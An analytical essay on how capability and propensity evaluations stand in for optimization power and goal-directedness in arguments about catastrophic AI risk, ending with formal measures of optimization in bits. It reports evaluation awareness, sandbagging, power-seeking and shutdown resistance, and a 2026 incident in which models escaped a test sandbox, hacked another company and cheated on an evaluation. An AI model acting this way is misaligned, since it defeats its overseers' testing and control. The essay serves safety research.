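# Capability and Propensity Evaluations as Proxies for Optimization Power and Goal-Directedness

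## What do capability and propensity evaluations measure, and what are they taken to stand for?

Companies that build large AI models and government institutes that examine them run two kinds of tests to find out whether a model could do serious harm. A capability evaluation measures what a model can achieve when testers give it a goal and help it do its best. A propensity evaluation measures how often a model behaves in a given way when it could behave otherwise. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, contrasts what a model can do when directed with what it tends to do by default.

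Take an imaginary coding assistant. Testers ask it fifty times to write a program that copies the passwords on a computer and sends them to a stranger, and forty of the programs work. That is a capability result of 80%. Then they hand the same assistant a thousand ordinary jobs, mostly web forms and payroll scripts, say nothing about passwords, and read the code that comes back. Three of the thousand programs contain a hidden password copier, which is a propensity result of 0.3%. (At a million jobs a day, that small rate would still mean 3,000 password copiers a day.)

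Real models show the same kind of gap. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, gives the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. It was able to write harmful text but usually refused. Users showed this ability by "jailbreaking" the model, that is, by wording requests to get around its safety training.

Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe mostly concern two other properties, which neither percentage measures directly. One is optimization power, which is how far a system moves outcomes up a preference ordering (a ranking of outcomes from worse to better), compared with what would have happened by default. A strong chess program has a lot of it in chess, because it wins games that random moves would lose. The other is goal-directedness, which is how far the pursuit of some goal explains a system's behaviour. Anyone who knows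 that the chess program plays to win can predict much of what it does. If a programmer rewrote it to lose as fast as possible, a goal would explain its play just as well, so its goal-directedness would be the same. Only its goal content, meaning which goal it pursues, would have changed. Researchers have formal measures of both properties, but developers rarely apply them to the models they sell. Developers run capability and propensity evaluations instead, and readers draw conclusions about optimization power and goal-directedness from the results.

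### From alignment evaluation to propensity evaluation

Much of the later literature follows *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) in dividing evaluations into two kinds. The paper, by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, is concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It recommends that developers run "dangerous capability" evaluations to test whether a model is able to cause such harm, and lists nine abilities to look for, including cyber-offence, deception and long-horizon planning. It also recommends "alignment" evaluations, where alignment has its usual meaning of a system behaving as its developers and users intend. These test whether the model has the propensity to cause such harm, for instance whether it pursues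 long-term goals that nobody gave it or resists being shut down.

Under their rule of thumb, which put capability first, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2023) turned this capability-first approach into a simple scheme. If the next model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, the developer may train it. If it might be able to, the developer tests whether it would try, and trains it only when confident that it would not.

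Hubinger defines both kinds of evaluation in terms of trying. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do a task if it were trying, and an alignment evaluation tests under what circumstances it would actually try. These definitions are clear and easy to remember, but describing a model as "trying" already assumes that it has goals, and anyone who wants to use the test as evidence of goal-directedness can't assume that. A definition based on frequency is safer, because an evaluator can count the password copiers in a thousand programs without assuming anything about why they are there.

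Soon afterwards, the name changed from "alignment evaluation" to "propensity evaluation". *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a 2024 forum post that its authors describe as unfinished, traces the first term to December 2021 and the second to an October 2023 online post about companies' safety policies. Shevlane and colleagues had already used "propensity" in their definition, but not in the name. In November 2023 Sharkey and colleagues, at the testing organisation Apollo Research, defined a propensity as a system's tendency to express one behaviour over another, but still told auditors to assess it with "alignment evaluations". Apollo Research then defined the two words separately in comments to NIST, the US standards agency. It defined alignment as the degree to which a system has a propensity to do what humans intend, so alignment is a judgement about propensities, and propensity is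 the wider notion.

The term "propensity" now covers a very wide range of traits. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) prefer it to "alignment" because it is more flexible and less loaded, and they note that the EU's code of practice for AI also recommends considering propensities. Their battery covers 28 propensities, including need for power, extraversion, hedonism and respect for tradition.

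Such tendencies also affect performance differently from abilities. More of an ability does not hurt, but both too little and too much of a propensity can, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) illustrates with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest average payoff, $15. An overcautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one goes for the $500, which is worth $5 on average. In educational testing, the standard formula for the chance of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the difference between them, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For propensities, the paper multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)), and rescales the product so that its peak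 is 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and L and U are the lower and upper edges of the band in which the model does well. If U goes to infinity, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary ability curve.

### Affordances, elicitation and thresholds

Before running a capability or propensity evaluation, evaluators have to decide which affordances the model gets, meaning the tools, access and permissions it has in a given setting. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could do so if it had a web browser and used it to find a calculator. The same model can therefore be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and they recommend auditing any decision to widen a system's affordances.

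Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. It can greatly change the result. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step made it significantly better. There may always be a better method that nobody has tried, which is one reason to treat a capability score as a lower bound. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capability among the basic limits of current methods.

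A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or to holding a model back. The idea is central to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), in which METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, proposed that developers say what level of capability they can handle safely with their current protections. A threshold is only as reliable as the test used to tell whether a model has reached it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for testers who have access to versions of a model that need no jailbreaking, and who can fine-tune the model and give it tools, as a determined attacker would.

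### What a proxy must do

A proxy is a measurable quantity that researchers use in place of a property they cannot measure directly. A good proxy measures the intended property, rises and falls with it, and keeps doing so outside the test.

Either of the first two conditions can hold without the other. Among schoolchildren, shoe size rises with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons, but teaching a child to read doesn't change their shoe size. Similarly, each generation of AI models has tended to be better than the last at many things at once, so a test score can track some property across generations without measuring it. The connection fails when developers change one without the other, as safety training tries to do by altering a model's behaviour while preserving its skills. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester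 et al., 2025) warns evaluators against a related mistake, confusing a metric with the quality it is supposed to capture. Evaluators who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the metric is any good.

Honesty shows how the second condition can fail. A truthful answer is correct, while an honest answer matches what the model represents as true. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* points out that if a model's knowledge grows while its honesty stays constant, its truthfulness score will still rise. Anyone who treats that score as a measure of honesty will wrongly report that the model became more honest. The post argues that developers' honesty tests at the time actually measured truthfulness. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues find that propensity tests more generally have the same problem, and that their results often mix tendency with ability when the test situations vary in difficulty.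 To avoid this, they wrote questions so easy that ability would hardly matter.

There is some encouraging evidence that measured propensities predict behaviour beyond the test used to measure them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues estimated models' propensities on one benchmark and successfully predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. Predictions from propensity and capability together were better than predictions from either alone. But they had used prompts to push the models towards each tendency, and the held-out tasks were also tests. It is harder to establish that a tendency carries over to ordinary use than to another test.

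Propensity evaluations look weakest as evidence of how a model would behave outside the test. Shevlane and colleagues observe that a model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent it. They also compare models that developers train to pass safety tests to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software cut emissions on the test bench but not on the road. Even without such training, a model might behave better in tests if it can tell when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), that the rate of evaluation awareness had risen from 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. When researchers suppressed this awareness, covert harmful behaviour increased, which suggests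 that the original test scores had made the models look safer than they were.

Capability evaluations also have a weakness of this kind, because models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. Hubinger thinks testers can do more about it, because they can train the model on the task being tested, which should bring out the ability if the model has it. He allows for exceptions, such as trial-and-error training in which the model never produces the successful action, so there is nothing to reward. This approach doesn't work for propensity, because training a model on a behaviour changes how often the behaviour occurs, which is what the testers set out to measure.

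### The two pairings

People usually infer optimization power from capability and goal-directedness from propensity. These inferences are natural because a model that can achieve difficult outcomes when told to seems able to steer events, and a model that keeps doing something nobody asked for seems to be pursuing a goal.

An incident from July 2026 shows why capability is paired with optimization power, and propensity with goal-directedness. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI was testing capability, but the evaluation also produced an example of unrequested behaviour.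 The break-in can be read as a sign of optimization power, and the lengths the models went to for the answers as a sign of goal-directedness. The episode is weaker evidence that the models had goals of their own, because the objective may have come from the people who set the task, as CSIS allows. It also doesn't measure a propensity, which is a rate and can't be calculated from a single event.

CSIS stresses that danger and misalignment can occur separately. An obedient model may help a criminal, and a harmless one may break rules while trying to be useful. This is a good reason to run both capability and propensity evaluations, but it doesn't show what either one stands for.

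Both pairings are assumptions, and there are reasons to doubt each even before considering experiments. In a capability evaluation, the testers choose the task, supply the goal and help the model perform the task. Optimization power is how far a system shifts outcomes from what they would otherwise have been, using whatever affordances it has. The two may well be correlated, but that needs evidence.

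The second pairing, of propensity evaluations with goal-directedness, looks shakier. A propensity evaluation counts a behaviour, and *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* states explicitly that such tests concern priorities in action and leave out motivation. If three of the thousand programs a model writes copy passwords, the cause could be a goal, or bad code that the model picked up in training and occasionally reproduces. A model that writes no such programs might still be very goal-directed in serving the user. Goal-directedness is also an amount, while many of the propensities in current batteries are positions on a scale, so knowing where a model sits between timid and reckless does not show how much of its behaviour a goal explains. Shevlane and colleagues treated goal-directedness as partly a matter of capability, since a system has to be able to pursue goals effectively, and partly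 a matter for alignment evaluations, which test whether the system is more goal-directed than its developer intended.

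## Which properties do arguments for catastrophic AI risk rely on?

How much these doubts matter depends on which property an argument for catastrophe needs. Three kinds of argument are common. In a loss-of-control argument, AI systems take power that nobody meant to give them. In a misuse argument, a person uses an AI system to do enormous harm. In an accident argument, a system does enormous harm without pursuing any goal.

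Short versions of the case for concern leave out these differences. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Power is the only property included in the argument. The second premise has to cover whatever would lead a powerful system to destroy humanity, which could be a goal of its own, a human order or a mistake.

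### Instrumental convergence

Loss-of-control arguments fill this gap with instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI system with harmless goals may still do harm. He described "drives", such as a drive to improve itself, as tendencies that a sufficiently advanced system of any design will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

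The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a thesis in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, across a wide range of goals and situations. He later listed self-preservation, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. For example, more money could help an agent cure malaria or corner the market in tin, and the agent would fail at either if someone switched it off.

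Bostrom's argument depends heavily on the inference he marks with "so". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help agents with many different goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they are likely to do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

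Goal Realization can be true while Goal Pursuit is false in two ways. An agent might have other goals that rule out the useful means, as Thorstad does, which is a matter of goal content. Or a system might not act consistently on its goals at all, which is a matter of goal-directedness. Thorstad notes this second possibility but sets it aside.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, spells out the loss-of-control argument in enough detail to check what each step needs. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Its premises concern the years up to 2070, and each one assumes the ones before it:

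1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will meet situations in which they do seek power, with high impact (say, more than $1 trillion of damage).
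5. Some of this power-seeking will scale up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in April 2021, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

Advanced capability is the property in Carlsmith's argument that is closest to optimization power. A system has it if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith thus defines it by task performance, which is close to what capability evaluations measure. He admits that the power a given skill confers can change quickly as society and technology change.

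The goal-directedness condition is agentic planning, which means that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith requires only that the system come close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner. The system doesn't have to maximise a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes), keep the same objectives in all circumstances or plan all the time. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to choose moves, meets this condition, but a thermostat doesn't, and neither does a language model that merely writes an excellent business plan on request.

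Strategic awareness is a kind of knowledge, so it is separate from both optimization power and goal-directedness. It requires a world model that represents reasonably accurately what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people and their surroundings. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) replaces this condition with situational awareness, which is close to evaluation awareness because it includes knowing whether one is in training or in deployment.

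The third premise is the first to rely on the content of a system's goals. Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned only if it is unintended and results from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it mispredicts a share price is therefore not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour also needn't involve seeking power. In one of his examples, the objectives of a system that runs an electricity grid lead it to supply only one of two towns during certain storms, but it doesn't try to get more computing power or stop engineers from taking it offline.

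The fourth premise depends on circumstances. Carlsmith observes that most people will never devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He concludes that power-seeking arises from an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances together. A propensity evaluation in which power is hard to obtain is therefore poor evidence about a deployment in which it is easy to obtain.

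Some small-scale evidence suggests that AI systems learn useful strategies that nobody rewarded. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world, rewarding them only for staying hidden or for finding the hiders. Both teams learned to take control of boxes and ramps. Carlsmith treats this as limited evidence, since it's unclear how much the players were planning and nobody had tried to discourage them from taking objects.

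The fifth premise requires the most optimization power, because the systems have to prevail against people who are trying to stop them. They can do this together, so no single system has to be overwhelmingly powerful.

### What the power-seeking theorem assumes

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of instrumental convergence a mathematical proof. They work with Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state s as

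POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the reward an optimal policy would collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for already being there, and E is the average over many possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay put or move to one other state it can never leave has a power of 2/3, because the extra option lets it choose the larger of two draws, which averages 2/3.

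The main results concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions. For example, suppose a robot is in a hallway with an off switch and a door. The switch shuts it down permanently, and the door leads to 99 rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. The robot is judged only on its average reward over an endless future. If each of the 100 possible endings has a different reward, and those rewards are shuffled among the endings in every possible way, shutdown is the best ending in one out of every hundred shuffles. In the rest, an optimal robot goes through the door.

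Turner and colleagues prove a general version by pairing reward functions. For every reward function that favours the smaller set of options, swapping the rewards produces another that favours the larger set. They conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. They also conjecture that such policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Now suppose that the robot tosses a coin at the door. It shuts itself down half the time, whatever the rewards are. A robot with a fixed reflex to press the switch shuts itself down every time. Shuffling the rewards changes which action would be best for these robots, but not what they do. The theorem is about which actions are best, so it predicts behaviour only if the agent reliably takes the best action, which a weakly goal-directed system often won't. Optimality also requires a lot of ability,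 since an optimal agent never fails to find the best route. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite problems and that learned policies in complex environments are rarely optimal, though they expect the main conclusions to generalise.

Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption that the decision-maker is optimal. It instead requires the decision-maker to be retargetable, meaning that changing a setting such as its reward function redirects it towards different outcomes. The result still doesn't cover the coin-tosser or the reflex robot. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), this means that learned policies will tend to seek power, for most reward functions, insofar as they optimise the reward from their training. That condition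 is an assumption about goal-directedness, and the mathematics can't establish whether a particular language model satisfies it.

Thorstad argues that the theorem proves too little even for a strongly goal-directed agent, partly because counting the ways to shuffle an agent's values doesn't show how likely the agent is to end up with any of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more bad shuffles without making him any more likely to be a criminal. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

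Another objection, Thorstad's Dreamland example, replaces the robot's off switch with a one-way corridor to 1,000 rooms where it can only count sheep. By the same counting, an optimal robot would choose the sheep rooms in about 91% of shuffles. If that prediction is right, power-seeking is easy to fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat the sheep rooms as one option because they are so alike, the original count of rooms was a poor guide too.

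I find it hard to see how the theorem alone could support a forecast after this, but it remains a useful result about incentives.

Even then, power in the theorem's sense is only the ability to achieve one's goals, as Thorstad points out, and it would also be useful to an agent that wants to save the whales. An argument that power leads to harm therefore needs a further assumption about what the agent's goals are.

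### How goal-directed would the systems have to be?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed enough for the loss-of-control argument to hold. She treats goal-directedness as something like a spectrum, with a thermostat near one end and a perfect utility maximiser at the other. No physical system is a perfect maximiser, because that would take too much computation, and many useful systems might be much less goal-directed.

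Grace imagines a household robot built from a huge number of if-then rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It could tidy the house reliably without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidy, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded. She also doubts that the market would reward single-mindedness. If a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal very thoroughly tends to cause havoc, its owner will be among the first to suffer. She notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

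Omohundro expected self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which would move them along the spectrum over time. Grace agrees that there may be some pressure in this direction but doubts that it always works. For example, an agent might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a problem and decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. She considers it an empirical question how strong the pressure is and how much goal-directedness a disaster would require.

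The engineer Eric Drexler had raised a related doubt in 2019. In his service model, advanced AI could consist of many specialised systems that each perform a bounded task, and it would not need a single agent that pursues goals across all of them.

Carlsmith replies that services can together form an agent. Suppose a company automates its chief executive's planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect long-term earnings, another generates plans that should score well, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits it into smaller jobs. None of these systems is trying to maximise earnings, but together they make plans to do so. An evaluator who tested the four systems separately could miss this combined behaviour. People could carry out some of the steps as a check, but Carlsmith expects pressure to remove them as they become the slowest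 part. Drexler disputes this.

Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect agentic planning anyway. It is useful for many of the tasks people want done, it may be the cheapest thing to build with the available methods, and it may emerge in sophisticated systems without anyone intending it. He relies mostly on the first reason, but warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires. He would be substantially comforted if agentic, strategically aware systems turned out to have no special advantage.

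Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work answers her points or that a slightly different version of the argument avoids them. Carlsmith's version avoids one of them because it doesn't assume utility maximisation. But showing that an imperfect maximiser can be dangerous doesn't establish how close to perfect it must be.

Grace suggested that demand might be mostly for systems that transform inputs, like the chatbots and image generators of 2022, but developers have since deployed language models as agents that take many actions in a row. Her question about the degree of goal-directedness is still open. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, call excessive goal-directedness a prerequisite for AI systems to use unethical or unsafe means towards a longer-term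 goal. They add that many ethical principles depend on limiting it, such as the principle that making money is good but not if it is done by fraud.

### Misuse

In a misuse argument, a person supplies the goal. Suppose a criminal group wants to black out a region and asks a model for help. The group may only need the model to write a plan, which would not count as agentic planning under Carlsmith's test. Grace argues more generally that a non-agentic system might do almost the same cognitive work as an agentic one if a person decides what the objective requires and asks for it.

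This argument depends on how much further the group gets with the model than without it. It therefore relies on the model's optimization power, with the group's existing knowledge and tools as the default. If a search engine would have helped just as much, the model adds little. The group also supplies many of the affordances, such as money, equipment and stolen passwords.

The model's propensities still matter for misuse, because it might refuse to help. But a jailbreak can defeat refusal, and refusal has little to do with whether the model has goals of its own. Goal-directedness towards assigned goals can make misuse worse, although misuse can happen without it. If a model can work on a task for days without supervision, a criminal group doesn't have to recruit skilled people, which makes misuse easier and available to more people.

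### Accidents

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that the loss-of-control argument assumes systems that coherently pursue the wrong objective over a long period. They also consider systems that fail by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. Based on measurements of how inconsistent models' errors are, they expect future AI to sometimes cause industrial accidents but to be less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal.

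An accident mainly requires affordances. An assistant that can edit a hospital's prescriptions could kill patients by misplacing a decimal point in one of every hundred thousand, even if it has no objective that their deaths would serve. More capability can make such errors rarer, but it also encourages people to give these systems more consequential work.

It is less clear that accidents could cause harm on the scale described in the other two arguments. Carlsmith compares them with a nuclear meltdown, whose contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid the clean-up. A system that never seeks power can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist when people intervene. That is reassuring if its existing power is modest, but a system that controls weapons could do catastrophic harm through a single error. A system that helped release a pathogen could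 do so without any further action, because the pathogen would spread by itself.

### Does danger require both properties?

Arguments for catastrophic risk from loss of control rely on both optimization power and goal-directedness. A system without much optimization power would fail if it tried to take over, which would make Carlsmith's fifth premise false. The fourth premise would be false without much goal-directedness, because even a system that designs brilliant computer chips would then have no tendency to seek power. Both properties must belong to the group of systems that act together, which may include components that would look harmless if tested separately.

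A system can have both optimization power and goal-directedness without posing a catastrophic risk. A strong chess program has both within chess, but it can only move pieces, and it has no representation of anything beyond the board. Goal content matters as well. Carlsmith notes that systems with unproblematic objectives would also have reasons to gain power, but those objectives could limit how they gain it. Any risk estimate that multiplied optimization power by goal-directedness would leave out both affordances and goal content.

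Arguments about catastrophic misuse and accidents don't rely on goal-directedness. Convincing evidence that a model had almost no goal-directedness would reduce concern about loss of control, but a criminal could still use the model, and it could still make a disastrous mistake.

| Argument | Optimization power | Goal-directedness | Goal content | Affordances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Enough to recognise and use helpful means | Enough to act on them consistently | Almost any goal, unless other values rule out the means | Some opportunity to gain power or resources |
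| Power-seeking theorem | Maximal: the agent always finds the best policy | Maximal, or at least behaviour that changes with the reward function | Most ways of shuffling the rewards | More options if the agent keeps running than if it shuts down |
| Loss of control | High, at least in aggregate | Substantial, but the necessary degree is unknown | A goal that unintended power would serve | Situations in which power is within reach |
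| Misuse | High compared with what the person could do otherwise | Little; more makes unsupervised misuse easier | The person supplies it | The person supplies many of them |
| Accident | Little, though people trust capable systems with more | None | None | Control over something dangerous |

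## How are optimization power and goal-directedness defined, and when do they disagree?

If a loss-of-control argument requires "high" optimization power or "substantial" goal-directedness, we need a way to measure how much of each a system has. Researchers have proposed several formal measures, and an example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shows where they differ. A mouse stands in the middle of a grid. A block of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can see which. It goes left or right, and then either has the cheese or doesn't. Suppose it goes to the cheese 80% of the time.

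### Optimization power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out the usual definition of optimization power in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a preference ordering and a way of weighing the possible outcomes, which for a finite set can mean simply counting them. Add up the weight of every outcome at least as good as the one the system achieved, divide by the total weight, and take minus the logarithm to base 2:

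bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

A later post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), uses the default distribution for P, meaning the probabilities of outcomes if the system did not act or took some default action. If eight outcomes are equally likely and the system gets the second best, the chance of doing at least that well by default was 2/8, or 2 bits. Each further bit halves the chance, so a one-in-a-million result is about 20 bits. Yudkowsky chose logarithms because real achievements are far less likely than that. For example, shuffling the letters of a book would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

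If the mouse's default is to step in a random direction, it has a 1/2 chance of getting the cheese, so getting the cheese is worth 1 bit. Missing it is worth 0 bits because every possible outcome is at least as good. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by the average number of bits over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, so the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 bits.

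Averaging scores removes the effect of luck. If the default is a lottery ticket with random numbers, someone who plays their family's birthdays and wins at odds of 14 million to one has achieved a 24-bit outcome, but playing birthdays still scores almost nothing on average. However, random behaviour can also have a positive average score. A mouse that ignores the cheese and steps at random averages 0.5 bits, because it gets the cheese half the time. With a very large number of equally likely outcomes, random behaviour averages about 1.4 bits. An average score therefore means little unless it is compared with the default's own average.

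Yudkowsky also argued that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizer, because the number measures how surprising an outcome would be without one. A commenter on his post objected that this resembles a familiar misuse of p-values, because it ignores how likely the outcome would be with an optimizer. For example, if any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

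Optimization power is also hard to measure if nobody knows what the system prefers. Any sequence of 30 coin flips counts as 30 bits of optimization if we suppose a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that supposing such a mind only makes sense if stating its goal and its strength shortens the whole description of what happens, and if there is no better description without optimization. For example, a coin that always lands heads can be described without giving it a goal.

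The definition ignores the resources used to reach an outcome. A program that finds a good chess move in a second gets the same number of bits as one that takes a year, if the preference ordering ignores time. Critics complained about this early on, although a reply in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) maintains that the measure implicitly includes resources such as computing cycles. Yudkowsky instead puts efficiency in his definition of intelligence, "efficient cross-domain optimization". He also distinguishes optimization power from impressiveness. People tend to give a chess program credit once, for the work of writing it, whereas the bits add up over every game it plays.

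Few people have tried to use the definition for practical measurement. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objects that the definition can't help identify the pace of AI development. Yudkowsky himself expected that nobody could calculate exact values for the vast majority of real problems, and offered the idea as a standard against which to compare rougher methods.

### What would have happened by default?

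The number of bits depends on the choice of default distribution, and that choice can change the result enormously. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) gives the example of a rocket that carries samples from another planet back to Earth. If the samples could by default be anywhere in the space around both planets, their arrival on Earth is very unlikely and counts as many bits, but it is much less surprising, and counts as fewer bits, if the default includes only the orbits that the rocket's fuel would allow. Altair concludes that there isn't always a clear, objective way to measure optimization, and that the more someone assumes about a system, the fewer bits they will find.

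Altair's other example is a crater. Probes that land on its slopes roll to the bottom, which is surprising compared with a flat landscape but expected by anyone who knows about the crater. The probes move up an ordering in which lower positions rank higher, although nothing in them represents the bottom or searches for a way to reach it. Altair therefore avoids the term "preference ordering". A system can thus have optimization power in the formal sense without having goals in the everyday sense.

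One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* found it strange that a program should stop being an optimizer as soon as its author knows what it will do. Another replied that the bits measure how surprising an outcome would be if no optimizer were present, so knowledge about the optimizer shouldn't affect them. This seems right as a reading of Yudkowsky, but it still requires deciding what the world would look like without the optimizer. A third commenter claims that this decision is basically the whole problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a default distribution that reflects the difference already contains most of the information the measure was supposed to provide.

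The same commenter describes two buttons that take equal effort to press. One brings about the best possible world, and the other produces a taco. If only one in a billion possible worlds is as good as the best one, pressing the first button counts as 30 bits of optimization. If half of all worlds are at least as good as the one with the taco, pressing the second counts as 1 bit. The commenter concludes that the measure depends on which state the world ends up in, not on how hard it was to get there.

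That is a sound objection to treating bits as a measure of effort or skill. It is a weaker objection to treating them as a measure of danger, since a person who can press a button that ends civilisation is dangerous however easy the button is to press. However, most of the 30 bits should be credited to whoever built the machine. If the default is instead a person in the same room who presses a button at random, the best world is worth 1 bit and the taco 0. The gap shrinks from 29 bits to 1 because this default already includes the button among the person's affordances.

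### Why utilities don't repair the measure

Bits depend only on the ranking of outcomes, so they don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose the default is an equal chance of $0, $90 or $100. An action that always gets $90 scores 0.58 bits. An action that gets $0 or $100 with equal chance scores 0.79 bits on average, even though it yields only $50 on average.

An obvious fix is to use a utility function instead of a ranking, but utilities have no natural zero or unit. Doubling every utility, or adding 100 to each, doesn't change an agent's choices, so it shouldn't change a good measure of optimization either.

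*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers several repairs and finds fault with them all. One replaces the share of probability in the formula with the share of default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If the cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has a utility of 0, all of the default expected utility comes from the cheese, so a mouse that gets it scores 0 bits. Adding 100 to both utilities lowers the share to 101/201, so the same mouse scores 0.99 bits.

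Measuring every utility from the worst outcome fixes the zero point, but it gives the worst outcome too much influence on the score, even if that outcome can't happen. Adding a trap with a utility of −100 and a probability of zero to the list of outcomes raises the mouse's score from 0 bits back to 0.99, although nothing about the mouse has changed. The post states that adding a terrible outcome makes the score arbitrarily low, but in the mouse's case the score goes up.

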